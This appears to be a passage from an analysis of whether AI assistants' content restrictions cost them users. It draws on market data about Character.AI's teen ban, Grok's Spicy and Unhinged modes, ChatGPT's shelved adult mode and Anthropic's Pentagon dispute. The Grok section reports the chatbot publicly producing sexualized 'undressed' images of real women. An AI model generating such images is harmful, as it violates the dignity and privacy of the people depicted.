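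The ban therefore applied to about 2 million people. They could still make videos and stories with the characters, but they lost the app's main feature, so most of their use was at risk. Adults kept that feature, although they might miss out on characters that teenagers would have written.

The leaving condition predicts that few adults would follow the teenagers. In the earlier character-platform example, the network benefit was 0.20 when everyone used the same service, and users who didn't mind the ban followed only after more than half of all users had left. If all 2 million teenagers moved to a single rival, the benefit would fall only to 0.16.

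Age-checking mistakes could matter more. In OpenAI's tests, its age-prediction system misclassified about 10 per cent of users, according to The Next Web. If Character.AI's system had the same error rate for every age group, it would correctly restrict 1.8 million minors and wrongly restrict 1.8 million adults. Some of those adults would probably leave rather than prove their age, as with ChatGPT's teen version.

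No reliable figures yet show how use changed after the ban, so these predictions remain untested. Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban took effect, according to Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Even a comparable later estimate would not be enough to judge the ban, because it would combine visits by banned teenagers and adults.

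### Grok's permissive modes

Grok has a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and videos and an "Unhinged" mode with a combative voice. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Several governments demanded information, introduced new regulations or threatened to suspend X and Grok, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes.

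By 9 January, Grok had limited image generation to paying subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics called the limit ineffective and insulting to the victims. X later restricted the feature further.

The number of Grok users rose at first. Daily downloads of the app rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, according to Big Technology. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* found that average daily use worldwide was 56 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. X's promotion of Grok does not seem to explain all of this growth, because the share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63 to 46 per cent over three quarters.

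Grok's growth did not last. Monthly downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data quoted by Social Media Today. Between April and June, the number of Americans using Grok each day fell by 28.2 per cent. Apptopia found that the people leaving were mostly casual users.

The scandal may have driven some users away, but use of Grok grew while the scandal was in the news and fell after the restrictions. Some users may therefore have left because Grok became stricter. Someone who had downloaded it to try the image tool would have had little reason to keep it once the tool cost money. If so, the fall in use supports the argument that refusals drive users away.

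The departure of curious visitors cannot explain the whole fall, because Grok ended up with a smaller market share than before the scandal. It had 12 per cent of American daily users in December 2025 and 8.7 per cent in June 2026. The June figure is lower partly because Apptopia had added Meta AI, which had 15 per cent of users, to its comparison. Without Meta AI, Grok's share would have been about 10 per cent, still below December's.

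Competition from better products is another possible cause. According to Blacker, the share of Grok users who also used Claude almost tripled between January and May, to 11.1 per cent. Claude is stricter than Grok, so these people were not looking for fewer refusals. In August xAI released a new model, and Grok's daily users increased by 1.9 per cent, the first monthly rise since February.

Grok's lax policy attracted many people but little revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that only 1.6 per cent of Grok's 117 million users paid for it, compared with roughly 5 per cent of ChatGPT's in 2025, and that 3 per cent of businesses had adopted xAI's products. Price and quality may explain much of this. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told prospective investors that Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes could expose it to regulatory and reputational risks, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s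 Problem Now*.

Grok's audience is also unusually male. In February, 82 per cent of its weekly American users were men, while ChatGPT's users were evenly split. Apptopia says the share of men had been falling, which suggests that the "undressing" images had not driven women away.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode, which would have allowed erotic content, in December 2025. It postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again before shelving the feature in March. When it announced the second delay, OpenAI said it had to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. A Crítica reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content in September.

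The Next Web gives several reasons for the decision. Models trained on data that included sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Age prediction also had a 10 per cent error rate, so if 100 million of a billion users were minors, it could let 10 million of them into adult mode.

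Some investors also thought the feature had a "relatively small upside". This bears on the leaving condition, because they apparently expected that few users would join or stay for erotic content, or that those who did would bring in little revenue. But they were also worried about OpenAI's reputation, so their view does not show that nobody would leave over the refusal.

ChatGPT's user numbers are a rough check on the estimate. If many people had been waiting for adult mode, some of them would probably have left when OpenAI shelved it. ChatGPT did lose users in the first half of 2026, but Blacker found that its daily American users had already fallen for four months in a row by February, all while OpenAI was still promising the feature.

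Grok did not benefit either. Its daily app users worldwide fell by 12.5 per cent from March to April, just after OpenAI's decision, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). This is evidence against there being a large group of ChatGPT users impatient for erotic content. The drop would not show whether a smaller group kept ChatGPT and took those requests to a specialised service. Grok's own new restrictions may also have put some people off.

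Keeping an old refusal is a weaker test of the estimate than adding a new one, because the people who cared most about erotic content had probably already found another service or had never relied on ChatGPT for it. Replika's case suggests that OpenAI would probably have lost more users if it had launched adult mode and withdrawn it a year later.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

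Many people still thought OpenAI had given in. A campaign called QuitGPT urged users to leave, and its Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most popular on all phones by Monday.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives Sensor Tower's estimates of the change from one day to the next in the United States:

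| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

The most widely quoted figure was a 295 per cent rise in ChatGPT uninstalls on the Saturday, but that rise was from a low base, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. Uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from Saturday to Tuesday, so ChatGPT lost about as many extra users in those four days as it would normally lose in eight.

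The fall in daily users also overstates the effect, since many people use assistants less at weekends. ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2 per cent compared with the previous week. Its daily users worldwide rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

ChatGPT's phone audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's at the time. Even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its own.

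#### How long the shift lasted

The rush to download Claude faded within months, but many of the new users stayed. American downloads fell 57 per cent from their March peak to 3.2 million in August, according to Apptopia. Claude's share of the American app market was about 17 per cent by June, 16.6 per cent in July and 14.4 per cent in August. In August Claude had 12.4 per cent fewer daily users than at its June peak, but still several times as many as before the dispute.

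The dispute was only one cause of this growth. Blacker attributed Claude's success in February largely to product improvements and to advertising that encouraged people to install it. Claude rose from 124th in the American App Store on 28 January to near the top 20 by 22 February, several days before Anthropic lost the contract. News of the dispute was already spreading by then, so it may also have contributed to this earlier rise. Anthropic made it easier to import memory at the start of March, which probably helped it keep some of the new users.

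It is also unclear how many of the newcomers gave up ChatGPT. The share of Claude's American users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 per cent in January to 65.8 per cent in May. Blacker concludes that Claude was not taking phone users from ChatGPT, since that share should have fallen if most newcomers had left ChatGPT. But Claude's daily users had increased about twelvefold since the start of the year. If the overlap was similar among daily users, the number who used Claude but not ChatGPT grew about tenfold, and some of them may have left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal.

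#### A refusal that cost users nothing

Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but the people who downloaded Claude could still ask it everything they could before. The refusal may have made Claude more attractive to them. In the leaving condition, *f* was zero for most of them and negative for those who admired the decision. The Pentagon took its business elsewhere.

The episode therefore shows that a refusal can attract people if it is public and they approve of it, but not that users welcome refusals of their own requests. Declining to write erotic fiction is unlikely to take an assistant to the top of the App Store. A parent might prefer that assistant, but would first have to hear about the policy.

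People were responding to how each company had behaved under pressure. The exact terms of the two companies' policies had little to do with the reaction, since OpenAI had obtained similar limits. A developer that wants its strictness to attract users may gain more from one well-known decision than from many refusals that only the refused users notice.

### Did ChatGPT's users leave for laxer assistants?

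Most of the assistants that gained market share also refuse many requests. Between August 2025 and February 2026, ChatGPT's share of daily American users fell by 15 percentage points, while Gemini's rose by about 12 and Grok's by about 3. Worldwide, ChatGPT lost 16 points, while Gemini gained 16 and Grok gained 2. According to Blacker, ChatGPT's American share fell by 7.2 points from January to April 2026, while Claude's rose by 11.6 and Gemini's stayed roughly constant.

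Some of Gemini's and Claude's gains will have come from newcomers or users of other apps. But if refusals had been the main reason for ChatGPT's decline, Grok should have done much better. In the first period, Grok gained about a fifth as much as ChatGPT lost, and it had lost that gain by June.

This does not prove that refusals have no effect on whether users stay. The leaving condition depends on the difference between two providers' policies. If ChatGPT and Gemini refuse roughly the same things, a user who switches between them avoids few refusals, so the switch is weak evidence of how much refusals matter to users. Measuring that would require a leading assistant to become much stricter than its rivals while its quality and price stayed the same, and none of the cases since 2021 comes close to meeting those conditions.

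A strict provider can also gain users despite its refusals. Suppose 100 newcomers choose between two assistants, and their views of the strict one's quality lead are spread evenly from −0.15 to 0.35. If it refused no more than its rival, 70 would choose it. If extra refusals lowered its value to each newcomer by 0.05, 60 would. An outsider might conclude that the policy did no harm because most newcomers still chose the strict assistant, but the refusals drove away one in seven of those it would otherwise have won. Claude may be in this position, because we can't tell from its growth how fast it would have grown with a laxer policy.

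Apptopia's market shares also leave out specialised services such as NovelAI and Venice.ai, so they would not show ChatGPT users taking only their refused requests there.
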